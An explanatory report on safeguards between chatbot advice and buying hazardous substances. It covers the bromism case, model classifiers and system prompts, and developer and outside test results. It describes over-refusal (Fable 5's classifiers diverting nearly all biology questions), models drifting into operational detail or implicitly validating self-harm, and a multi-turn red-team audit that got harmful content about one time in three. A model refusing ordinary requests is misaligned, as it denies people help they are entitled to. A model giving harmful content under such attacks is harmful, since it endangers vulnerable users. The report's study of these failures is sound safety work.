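# Where to place safeguards between AI advice and the purchase of hazardous consumer substances

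## From a question to a purchase: where a safeguard can act

Shops, pharmacies and websites sell many chemicals, pesticides and medicines that can seriously injure or kill someone who misuses them. Most people who buy these hazardous consumer substances use them as the maker intended. Governments have long limited the sale of the more dangerous ones through access controls, which are rules or checks on who may buy a substance, how much they may buy, who may sell it and what records are kept. Chatbots have added an earlier point for intervention, because people can now ask an AI model about a product before buying it. A model safeguard is anything that changes what the model says or does about a hazardous substance, from its training to filters on its output. Developers run the model safeguards and sellers apply most of the access controls, usually without contact with each other.

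### The bromism case

One published medical case includes every step from a question to a purchase and an injury. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who developed bromism, a poisoning caused by bromide building up in the body. Bromism can cause paranoia, hallucinations and poor coordination. The man had been reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised that all the advice concerned sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to cut out chloride as a personal experiment.

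He consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and came away with the idea that bromide can replace chloride. When he asked, only OpenAI could have intervened, through the model, which had only the text of his question and anything he had typed before it. Much depends on whether that text mentioned food, which nobody knows.

The doctors never had his chat log, but they infer from the timeline that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both now several generations old. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide. It noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The doctors presume a medical professional would have asked. In a test described in the Ars Technica article *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, however, ChatGPT listed bromide only as an option for cleaning or disinfecting. Neither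 test shows what the man was originally told, since replies vary and build on earlier messages. The only direct evidence is his own account, which he gave while recovering from psychosis, and the doctors thought that what he had read was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. Some retellings omit this uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested he swap one salt for the other.

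The right safeguard depends on what the model told the man, which is in doubt. If it recommended bromide as a food, the answer was false and the remedy is a more accurate model. If it gave a correct answer about cleaning and he applied it to his diet, a check for factual accuracy would have passed the answer, even though it lacked a question about his purpose or a warning that people must not eat bromide. If he asked about chloride in the abstract, that warning would have to go to every chemistry student who asks the same thing, which is a small but real drawback. OpenAI's reply to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* pointed to its terms, which say the service is not for diagnosis or treatment, and added that the company trains its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Only the training could have helped at this step,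 because the terms are the same whatever the user asks.

The man then obtained sodium bromide from the internet. Eichenberger and colleagues do not record the seller, the listing or the quantity, so this paragraph describes online sales in general. While a customer is choosing a product, the website has the customer's search terms, and whoever writes the listing can state what the product is for and warn against eating it. Once the customer orders, the seller knows the product, the quantity, and the customer's name, means of payment and address, and perhaps has a record of past orders. The seller could refuse the order, cap the amount or ask what the buyer wants the product for. Unless the seller asks about the intended use, nothing in an order for an ordinary quantity would distinguish this man from a customer who wants the product for cleaning.

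Delivery adds little protection. A courier sees little more than the parcel and the delivery address, though they can check a document if the seller or the law requires it. The seller can also cancel in the days between order and arrival if they have reason to doubt the order.

After that, the man was on his own for three months. The label on the container was the only safeguard certain to be present. A second question to ChatGPT, about his thirst or insomnia, would have been another chance for a safeguard to act, but without the chat log nobody can tell whether he asked one.

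He finally went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. The doctors and colleagues at a poison center identified bromism as the most likely cause from his unusual lab results, which included a falsely high chloride reading produced by bromide. Within a day his paranoia worsened, he tried to leave, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. The doctors could measure the bromide in his blood, but they did not know how it got there until he improved and told them about the salt, the chatbot and the purchase. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable, off medication, two weeks after discharge.

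People developed bromism long before they could ask an AI model for advice. In the early twentieth century, many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide salts, and doctors thought bromism contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. Cases fell steeply when the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated that use between 1975 and 1989. *Bromine and Bromism*, a psychiatrist's 2025 article in Psychiatric Times, credits regulation with making a once-common condition rare, and notes that people still develop it from supplements, remedies and other products with no chatbot involved. Regulation took bromide out of medicines but did not stop its sale for other purposes, and anyone can now reach those sellers online.

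### Four kinds of user

The man was misinformed. He wanted to be healthier, he had no reason to hide what he was doing, and a clear sentence at the right moment would probably have stopped him. Other people type much the same question, or place an identical order, for different reasons. One is in crisis and may be thinking of self-harm, and another means to harm somebody else. The ordinary buyer, who has a drain to clear or a headache to treat, is by far the most common of the four.

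Nobody counts ordinary buyers, because nothing happens to them that a hospital would record. Poison centers do record harmful or worrying contact with a substance. National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* reports that American centers handled nearly 2.1 million human exposures that year, about 6 for every 1,000 people. Of these, 77.8% were unintentional and 17.7% intentional. The centers also took about 286,000 calls from people who only wanted information, which suggests that questions about poisons are very often about safety.

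The intentional exposures were less common than the unintentional ones but far more serious. About 7.6% of them ended in a major effect or death, compared with 0.3% of the unintentional ones. That is roughly 28,000 serious outcomes from intentional exposures and 5,000 from unintentional ones. The safeguard that would prevent the most frequent accident is therefore probably different from the one that would prevent the most deaths. The American table has no row for people who poison others, and its row for "other" reasons covers only 0.9% of cases.

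According to the National Poisons Information Service, overdoses in self-harm make up the majority of adult poisoning episodes in the UK, while young children's exposures are commonly unintentional. In the American data, however, 64.1% of exposures among people aged 20 and over were unintentional. Much of the gap probably comes from who calls. American centers hear from families at home, and two thirds of the exposures they handled needed no medical intervention. The British service advises health professionals who are already treating a patient.

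Young children also complicate the scheme because they neither ask the chatbot nor buy the product. Among American children under six, 99.2% of exposures were unintentional. The buyer in these cases had an ordinary purpose, so a check on the buyer's intentions would have found nothing wrong. A model can still mention safe storage, and a seller can supply a child-resistant cap.

The four kinds of user respond so differently that a safeguard that works well for one can be useless for another. A plain warning, for example, would probably have been enough for the man with bromism, and it delays an ordinary buyer by a few seconds. It offers little to a person in crisis, who needs time and human contact more than a fact about toxicity, and it does nothing to stop someone who wants to hurt another person.

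Identity checks can deter a buyer who plans to harm someone, because he has reason to fear a record with his name on it. A misinformed buyer has no such reason, so he would show his passport and still take the product home.

Public health has long relied on means restriction to protect people in crisis, preventing injury or death by making a dangerous method harder to obtain. Smaller packs or pharmacist-supervised sales can put delay or human contact between an impulse and an act. These measures can work without anyone knowing what the buyer intends, which is a great advantage when the buyer won't disclose it. They also affect every buyer, including people who only want to treat a headache.

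When a model refuses a request, it withholds help from a person who has made a harmful purpose clear, but it can also fail other users. If it refuses a misinformed person without giving a reason, that person remains misinformed. If it refuses someone who wants to know what to keep away from a child, it is over-refusing, which means turning down a harmless or safety-seeking request because it resembles a dangerous one.

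### What the model and the seller can each see

Most of these difficulties would go away if either the developer or the seller could tell which kind of person was asking, but each has only part of the evidence.

| Information | Available to the AI model | Available to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whatever the user chooses to say, true or false | Rarely, unless someone asks |
| Signs of distress or hostility | Those in the conversation, sometimes in earlier ones | Few online; staff may notice some face to face |
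| Identity | Usually no more than an unchecked account | Name and payment details, or a document where the law requires one |
| Product and quantity | Only if the user mentions them | Yes |
| Address | Rarely | Yes, for a delivery |
| Whether a sale took place | Only if the user comes back and says so | Yes |
| What the buyer did with the product | Only if the user says so | Almost never |

An AI model has access to the user's stated purpose and the rest of the conversation, while a shop has nothing comparable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. But Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, acknowledges that the model typically cannot verify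 what users say about themselves or their intentions. Anthropic therefore wants the model to imagine the same message coming from 1,000 different people and choose the best reply across all of them, so that each answer is more like a policy than an individual decision. Under this approach, the model should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the help to harm others, because the danger is so great. It can answer others even if most senders mean ill, provided the possible harm is slight or the benefit to the rest is large.

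A seller who sees 1,000 identical baskets is in a similar position. The seller has more reliable facts, since a card payment and a delivery address are harder to invent than a story, but these don't help identify two of the four users. The misinformed man and the person in crisis can both give their real names, buy a normal amount and have it sent home. A seller is most likely to notice a problem when the quantity is unusual, when the buyer has no plausible trade or household use for the product, or when the law requires the buyer to show a licence.

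A single company rarely sees both the conversation and the order, since the AI developer handles one and the seller the other, and weeks may pass between them. Combining their records would obviously reduce privacy, and many of the people affected would be ordinary buyers. A purchasing agent, an AI assistant that can choose goods, fill a basket and prepare or complete a payment for a user, would bring much of this evidence into a single system.

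### Missed cases, false alarms and substitution

Any safeguard that tries to pick out dangerous requests or orders will miss some of them and raise false alarms by stopping or flagging some harmless ones. Making the safeguard more sensitive reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, and when danger is rare their number grows quickly. OpenAI compares the problem to a medical test in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025): if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

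In the same document, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Among 100,000 users, a detector that finds 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are hypothetical) would find 135, miss 15, and raise about 1,000 false alarms, more than seven for each person found. A stricter detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, but would generally miss more of these people. Only some of the 150 will be discussing a product that anyone could buy, so the ratio of false alarms to correct detections is probably worse for hazardous purchases.

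The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If the model adds a warning or a crisis line number, 1,000 false alarms mean that 1,000 people spend a moment reading it. If a shop cancels the order, 1,000 people go without something they were entitled to buy, and if the shop reports them to the police, the harm is far greater. Weak evidence can therefore justify a mild response, but a severe one needs either strong evidence or a substance dangerous enough to justify the harm from false alarms.

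Even a correct alarm may not prevent the harm, because the person may substitute another source, substance or method. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from limits on the sale of medicines. The rate probably varies with the user. Someone planning to hurt another person can take time to look for a second supplier, whereas a crisis may pass before the person tries to buy again. A misinformed user may substitute without knowing that anyone tried to protect him. If one chatbot refuses him without explanation, he can ask another or go straight to the shop, where the seller will have no reason to doubt him.

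## Safeguards inside the AI model

A chatbot's developer decides much of what a reply about a pesticide or a painkiller can contain before anyone asks the question. The developer writes a policy, trains the model to follow it, and adds instructions and automatic filters. In a few cases, a person also reviews the conversation afterwards.

### From written policy to account action

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list output the company does not want its chatbot to produce, including content that encourages or enables dangerous activities, such as instructions for suicide and other self-harm. Google describes this as an aspiration, as any such policy is. A short rule settles the obvious cases but leaves unclear whether a chatbot "enables" a dangerous activity by naming the ingredients of a drain cleaner when the manufacturer prints them on the bottle.

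Developers train the model to follow the policy. People or other models grade its answers against the policy, and the developer adjusts the model so that good answers become more likely. For conversations about suicide, Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes taking guidance from clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience, whom the International Association for Suicide Prevention brings together. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT in October 2025, and its *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* estimates that the work cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Training covers wordings that nobody foresaw, which a list of banned phrases could not do. But it only makes the model tend to follow the policy, so the model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

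The company running a chatbot then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Rewriting a system prompt is much quicker than retraining a model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its new models' responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely fixed the problem in these models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by updating the system prompt of its consumer app. The update helped only people using that app. Businesses that reach the same models through an API, a direct connection for software, have to write their own instructions.

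Classifiers are small AI systems that check messages for signs of danger. Some check the request before the model answers, and others check the answer. Anthropic runs them on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If one flags a sensitive biology question, which can include toxicology, an older model answers instead. The company's suicide and self-harm classifier has a milder effect. *Protecting well-being of users* explains that it displays a banner directing the user to crisis services such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States and Canada or the Samaritans in Britain.

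Some safeguards depend on the user's age. OpenAI applies stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. These limits cover subjects including self-harm, dangerous activities and access to age-restricted goods, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A wrong prediction either denies an adult some answers or gives a teenager answers meant for adults. Anthropic limits its consumer app to adults. However, *Online Harms AI Audit*, a Canadian study by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's chatbot in May and June 2026 and found that none of them checked users' ages.

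OpenAI also uses a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations, and looks for misuse after it has happened. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes offline detection, efforts to disrupt threats, and more cautious treatment of accounts that the company considers higher risk. It is about cyberattacks, so it does not show how often OpenAI takes such steps over a question about poison. A later review cannot change the answer the user has already received. It might still happen before a parcel arrives, but a reviewer who restricts an account has no ordinary way to stop an order at a shop.

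### A flat refusal or a partial answer

A developer also has to choose how the model responds when it recognizes a risky question. The simplest response is a flat refusal, which discloses nothing and is easy for testers to check. The alternative is to give safety information and withhold operational detail, meaning anything that would help someone cause harm.

Suppose a user asks how dangerous a garden pesticide is and gives no reason. The model can give a partial answer, saying that the pesticide is poisonous, that the user should keep it in its original container away from children, and that they should call a poison center at once if anyone swallows it. The model leaves out amounts and can ask what prompted the question. This answer gives a parent or a gardener what they need, and it gives a person in crisis an opening to talk, perhaps with the number of a crisis line. Somebody who wants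 to poison a neighbor learns only what is already on the label. The main advantage of a partial answer for hazardous consumer substances is that the model doesn't have to guess which of these four people is asking.

Partial answers are harder to get right, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests, Claude Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then drift into related operational detail in answers meant to reduce harm. Questions about illegal substances accounted for most of the model's decline from its predecessor. Many of the answers that Anthropic marked down had discouraged drug use, and some may have been defensible, since the company says it deliberately grades strictly. In July 2026 Anthropic had noticed something similar in Claude Opus 5, whose answers in some harm-reduction settings were longer and more detailed than the company wanted.

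Advice on how to do something dangerous more safely can also help someone do it. A developer may reasonably let a model give some advice of this kind about illegal drugs, because the user may take the drug anyway. Most questions about household products don't raise this problem. Using a cleaning product safely means using it in the ordinary way, which a short answer can explain. Refusing outright still makes sense when a user has said they want to hurt someone, because even a harmless-looking detail might help them do it.

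The choice also affects how developers measure success. OpenAI's main score is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that its policies do not forbid. A model could score 100% by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measures how often a model refuses legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures over earlier models and gives fewer needless or judgmental caveats.

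### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed recent figures. The table shows its September 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the consumer app's system prompt.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Model alone, through the API | With the consumer app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all subjects: harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Benign requests, all subjects: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
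| Risky single messages on suicide and self-harm: harmless responses | 99.30% | 100% |
| Benign single messages on suicide and self-harm: refusals | 0% | 0.45% |
| Longer conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% |

The single messages covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. For the longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts described a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. A conversation passed only if every response was appropriate, so a score of 60% does not mean the model gave dangerous information in the other 40%. For example, reviewers found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping in responses that otherwise discouraged it. The margins of error are wide, at 14 percentage points for the model alone and 7 with the system prompt.

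Even so, the gap between 60% and 94% is too large to be noise. A page of instructions seems to improve responses in long conversations about suicide more than several generations of training have, since the other recent Claude models score between 54% and 69% without it. Anthropic left its production classifiers and monitoring out of these tests, so users of the app have further protection. Customers of a business that connects to the API and writes no safety instructions may have much less protection.

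OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor in every safety category. The test conversations are modeled on difficult real ones, chosen because existing models handled them badly, so the scores do not estimate how often ordinary users get a bad answer. One set covers self-harm and violence in conversations where no single message reveals the user's intention and the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. Astra also made significant gains on this set, which is probably the closest of OpenAI's tests to a purchase inquiry, because a person in crisis may ask about a product without saying why.

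OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on hard cases. The share of acceptable responses rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for people expressing an intention to harm themselves, from 72% to 80% for requests about non-violent illicit acts, and from 78.2% to 83.4% for requests about violent ones. The two illicit categories are the closest in that comparison to a question about misusing a chemical, and both remained well below self-harm in October.

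Google publishes less detail. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which describes a model Google has since replaced, reports only how safety results on automated tests changed from the previous version. Google says safety improved and unjustified refusals stayed low, but without a starting figure, readers can't tell how often the model fails.

Anthropic's card has no separate score for household chemicals, pesticides or over-the-counter medicines. Its chemical evaluations concern weapons, and they led the company to conclude that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. That is a good reason for strict classifiers, but a shopper's question about a weedkiller falls under the general tests, which average its result with others.

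### What outside researchers found

Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 2025 with 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, which clinicians rated on a five-level scale of risk. The researchers asked each chatbot each question 100 times and sorted the 9,000 replies by whether they answered the question directly (HealthDay, *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions*, 2025).

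All three chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest questions and typically pointed the user to professionals, friends or crisis lines, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*. McBain called this "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). However, ChatGPT directly answered 78% of questions at the next-highest risk level, which clinicians still considered dangerous, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports. The chatbots also hesitated to answer questions from people looking for therapeutic help.

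Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test on newer models in *Beyond Simulations*, comparing six general-purpose models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the results for Ash are not independent. The table gives the average share of direct answers at three of the five risk levels.

| Model | Very low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
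|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 61.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 68.7% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 66.1% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.8% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 63.0% | 19.4% | 2.4% |
| Ash | 5.3% | 18.3% | 0% |

At the highest risk level, the models almost never answered directly, although GPT-5.1 usually answered one of the six questions. GPT-5.1 also did worse on high-risk questions than its predecessor, GPT-5, so a newer model is not always more careful.

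The paper presents Ash's low rates of direct answers as a strength, which they are for high-risk questions. But Ash also directly answered only about one in twenty of the questions that clinicians considered least risky. That may suit a therapy product, where even a request for a statistic can be a way to start a difficult conversation, but in a general assistant it would be over-refusal. Directness is also a crude measure, because some medium-risk questions came from a person who disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, and a good answer to that person is direct.

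Results also depend heavily on the questions, and testing with only one set can make a model look safer than it is. On two older sets of unsafe requests, every model Stamatis and colleagues tested behaved properly nearly 100% of the time. On prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, the three GPT-5 models produced potentially harmful content in 12% to 44% of replies, the three other general models in roughly 8% to 13%, and Ash in 0.4%. The researchers tested the general models through APIs, without the filters and instructions of the finished products.

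The same team then examined real use, which is studied much less often in this field. It randomly sampled 20,000 Ash conversations, half from September and half from December 2025. An AI judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. Clinicians read the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

The classifier caught 456 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Among the other 344, clinicians confirmed 80 real cases. If all 456 of the classifier's detections were also real, it missed about 15% of the total, and if some were false alarms, it missed a larger share. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the conversational model gave the user crisis resources on its own. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. This is good evidence for having both the classifier and the model's own safeguards.

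The paper's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 in 800. The denominator is every conversation the judge flagged, including the 264 that clinicians found harmless. Measured against the 80 real cases that the classifier missed, the rate is just under 4%. Clinicians also read 600 randomly drawn conversations to look for cases the judge had missed. They found six real cases, and Ash had supplied crisis resources in all of them. Because six cases is a small sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5% of all conversations, by the paper's calculation. That would be a large share of the risky conversations, which made up only about 1% of the sample. The audit also recorded whether a helpline number appeared in the conversation, but not whether anyone called it.

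In the Canadian audit, researchers set out to obtain harmful content from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's chatbot over several turns of conversation. About one attempt in three succeeded, and the content obtained was relevant to six of the seven harms in Canada's online safety law. People who choose a mental-health chatbot are mostly looking for help. Because the audit used deliberate attacks, its success rate is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

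Safeguards differ widely between products. One attack succeeded about two times in three on one product but almost never on another, a fortyfold difference. In one comparison using versions of the same request, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's product blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also found that Claude's protection was in the model itself, while Meta's was in a separate classifier. An update to Gemini during the audit left its overall failure rate about the same but made it safer on some harms and less safe on others. An audit can therefore go out of date whenever a developer changes the product, and users have no way to notice.

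### The cost of refusing too much

A developer who counts only harmful answers will miss the problems that refusals cause. These problems appeared quickly with Claude Fable 5. At its launch, Anthropic's classifiers diverted almost every biology question to an older model, because the company's tests had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flood of false positives and calls the over-blocking a running joke among users, some of whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Outside testers also had trouble, including Vals AI, which reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

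In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules. Its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that diversions on biology fell by about 85%, with the clearest improvement for everyday health and educational questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means. This implies that Anthropic came to see most of the original diversions as unnecessary. The current version, Claude Fable 5.2, still has strong biology safeguards, and Anthropic invites organizations in biomedical research to apply for a less restricted model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

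Diverting a question to an older model is much better than refusing it, since the user still gets an answer. The older model is probably good enough for someone asking about a household product. Diversion is a bigger problem for professionals such as toxicologists, whose ordinary work resembles the requests that the classifier is meant to stop.

Standard tests would have missed these refusals because they leave out the production classifiers, which were doing most of the blocking. In those tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of Anthropic's benign requests through the API and 0.59% with the consumer app's system prompt. A fair measure of over-refusal has to cover the whole product, because users can't tell which layer blocked their request.

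Low refusal rates can also affect many people. American poison centers took about 286,000 information calls in 2024. If all of those questions had gone to a chatbot that refused 0.34% of them, as Fable 5.1 did in Anthropic's test, about 970 would have gone unanswered. At the 1.54% rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Sonnet 5, about 4,400 would have. These estimates assume that callers' questions resemble the test questions, which nobody has shown.

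Most of those callers could wait or ask elsewhere, but a parent whose toddler has just swallowed something cannot. The details in that parent's message (a product, a child, an amount) may be the same ones that trigger a classifier. None of the tests described above used questions from poison centers, so they can't show how often a chatbot refuses in an emergency or how long a refusal delays help. Developers could find out cheaply by testing the finished product on the kinds of question that poison centers already answer. Until they do, the sensible default is to include a poison center's phone number in every refusal that mentions a poisonous product.

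Refusals can also do harm over time. If a chatbot refuses to answer an honest question about bleach, the person may stop asking it about safety and miss its later warnings.

### What a developer cannot reach

Each of these safeguards covers only one company's product, and the fortyfold gap in the Canadian audit suggests that a second chatbot may well answer a question the first refused. Careful developers can't close that gap themselves, but they can make users less likely to switch chatbots by explaining refusals and offering some help, since a user who has received a useful answer has less reason to look for another.

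The Canadian researchers describe the developer API as a thin, permissive baseline that everything built on it inherits. A shop that adds a chatbot to its website through an API gets the model's trained behavior but not the system prompt of the developer's own app, and it may not know that it needs one. Anthropic encourages businesses to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress, but it can't ensure that each business writes good ones.

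Safeguards are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These models can still be cautious. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, both open-weight, gave few or no direct answers to the high-risk questions in the *Beyond Simulations* tests. But that caution is the only safeguard that comes with the download. Classifiers, crisis banners, age estimates and account records depend on a company's servers, so a person running the model on their own computer has none of them. That person can also retrain the model to behave differently, and the developer can't recall the copy or correct it with an update.

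A developer can protect an open model more durably by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This may work for specialized weapons research, which few people need, but it works badly for consumer products. A model that had never learned which cleaning products are poisonous could not warn anyone about them, and the same facts would still be on the packaging.

Even the best safeguards in a chatbot depend on what people tell it. The man with bromism may have asked about chloride without mentioning food. A person in crisis may ask only which shops are open, and without earlier warning signs, an assistant will answer, as it should. Many buyers already know which product they want and go directly to the seller without asking an AI model.

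## What earlier limits on dangerous information achieved

Newspapers, search engines and governments restricted dangerous information long before AI developers did. Almost all the research on their efforts concerns suicide, so it can guide safeguards for a person in crisis but is of little help with someone who plans to poison somebody else. Restriction may even be the wrong approach for the man with bromism, who needed more information.

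### Guidelines for the press

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after news coverage of suicide. It is named for a Goethe novel that appeared to inspire imitation in eighteenth-century Europe. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, a study of a century of Austrian reporting, describes how details of a method might give a vulnerable reader a shortcut to a decision, and how a reader might also identify with the person who died. By contrast, stories about people who came through a crisis seem to reduce suicidal thinking, which researchers call the Papageno effect.

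Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, a public health researcher in Vienna, and colleagues pooled 31 studies of news coverage from 1947 to 2016. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports their finding that suicides rose by 13% after extensive reporting, and that suicides by the same method rose by 30% when the reports mentioned the method. Because total suicides also rose, the extra deaths were probably not all among people who would otherwise have used another method.

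The best-known attempt to change coverage took place in Vienna, where suicides and attempts on the subway had been rising since 1984. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for reporters and began asking newspapers to drop or reduce their coverage. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck studied the years 1980 to 1996 and found that these suicides and attempts fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, which reviews the Vienna studies, notes that the numbers stayed low in later years.

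If each of those 22 incidents had been equally likely to happen in either half of the year, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. That calculation understates the probability, because incidents that prompt imitation are not independent and the guidelines arrived at a peak, when numbers often fall anyway. An earlier analysis found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports, but it did find a 75% decrease that lasted five years, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Something else could still have changed in Vienna at the same time.

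*Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review, found some evidence that the fall in subway suicides was not just a shift to other methods, since the guidelines seem to have contributed to a lower national suicide rate. It found no other study of reporting guidelines at a particular site.

Evidence from other countries is weaker. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries or regions. After guidelines were published, news items were 33% more likely to leave out the suicide method. Only three studies, one Austrian and two Canadian, measured suicides. Their combined result was a 3% fall in suicides, with a margin of error from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, but their results varied so much that the average means little.

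The Austrian study, which compared about 17 years before the guidelines with 18 years after, found the largest reduction. The effect was clearest in regions where the media worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. In Canada, some journalists opposed them. Scotti Requena and colleagues could not test whether cooperation from the media explains the difference, because many studies did not record how the guidelines were put into practice. It is still the most plausible explanation, and it suggests that a written policy achieves little by itself.

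### Search results and helpline notices

A search engine can change which pages appear and in what order, or leave the results unchanged and add a notice with a helpline number. Google introduced such a notice in 2010.

In May 2007, Lucy Biddle and colleagues searched for information about suicide methods on the four most popular search engines, and they reported the results in *Suicide and the internet*. They knew from research on search behavior that people rarely look beyond the first page of results. When the search was repeated in 2014, blogs and discussion forums had grown from 3% to 18.5% of the top results, and general information sites from 9% to 21.7%. These counts can't show what anyone did after reading the pages.

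The best study of helpline notices, *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019), analyzed anonymous searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan over ten months in 2016 and 2017. Google showed notices in all four places, while Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, Bing users were about as likely as Google users to go on to search for suicide methods. Clicking on a notice also made little difference, as 38.6% of people who clicked made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who did not.

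The mix of search results mattered slightly more. When more of the pages shown were about prevention, people were more likely to search for help in the following week, with a hazard ratio of 1.18. The researchers measured prevention pages as a fraction of the results, so this 18% difference seems to compare results that include no prevention pages with results that include only prevention pages. A realistic reordering would have a smaller effect. The study also has a serious limitation, since a search log cannot show whether someone called a helpline, which is the purpose of a helpline notice.

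*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports how many calls came from an American advertisement for the national helpline that ran for 16 days in 2019. Google showed it 16,505 times, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 of those clicks led to a call. Many of the same pages probably carried Google's own notice already, so a second offer of help in a different form seems to have reached people whom the notice had not. But the study had no comparison group, so it is unknown how many of the callers would have called anyway.

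A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, offered personal stories and calming activities as well as helplines. People clicked on its advertisements about 5% of the time overall, but searches about a specific method produced only four clicks from 223 showings, and none of those visitors used the site. The sample is tiny, but these searches are the closest to a purchase.

### Action against harmful websites

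Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires providers of websites and apps where users can see each other's posts to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering illegal content, including content that intentionally encourages or assists suicide. Providers must also remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. In 2026 self-harm was added to the Act's priority offences, which already included suicide, according to Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act.

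Ofcom's first case, *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), concerned a forum based in the United States that the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, links to more than 130 deaths in Britain. The investigation began on April 9, 2025, and the provider started to block British visitors on July 1. Evidence from the Samaritans in November led Ofcom to conclude that the block was unreliable. In May 2026, Ofcom found the provider in breach of the Act, fined it £950,000 and prepared to ask a court to order internet companies to block the site.

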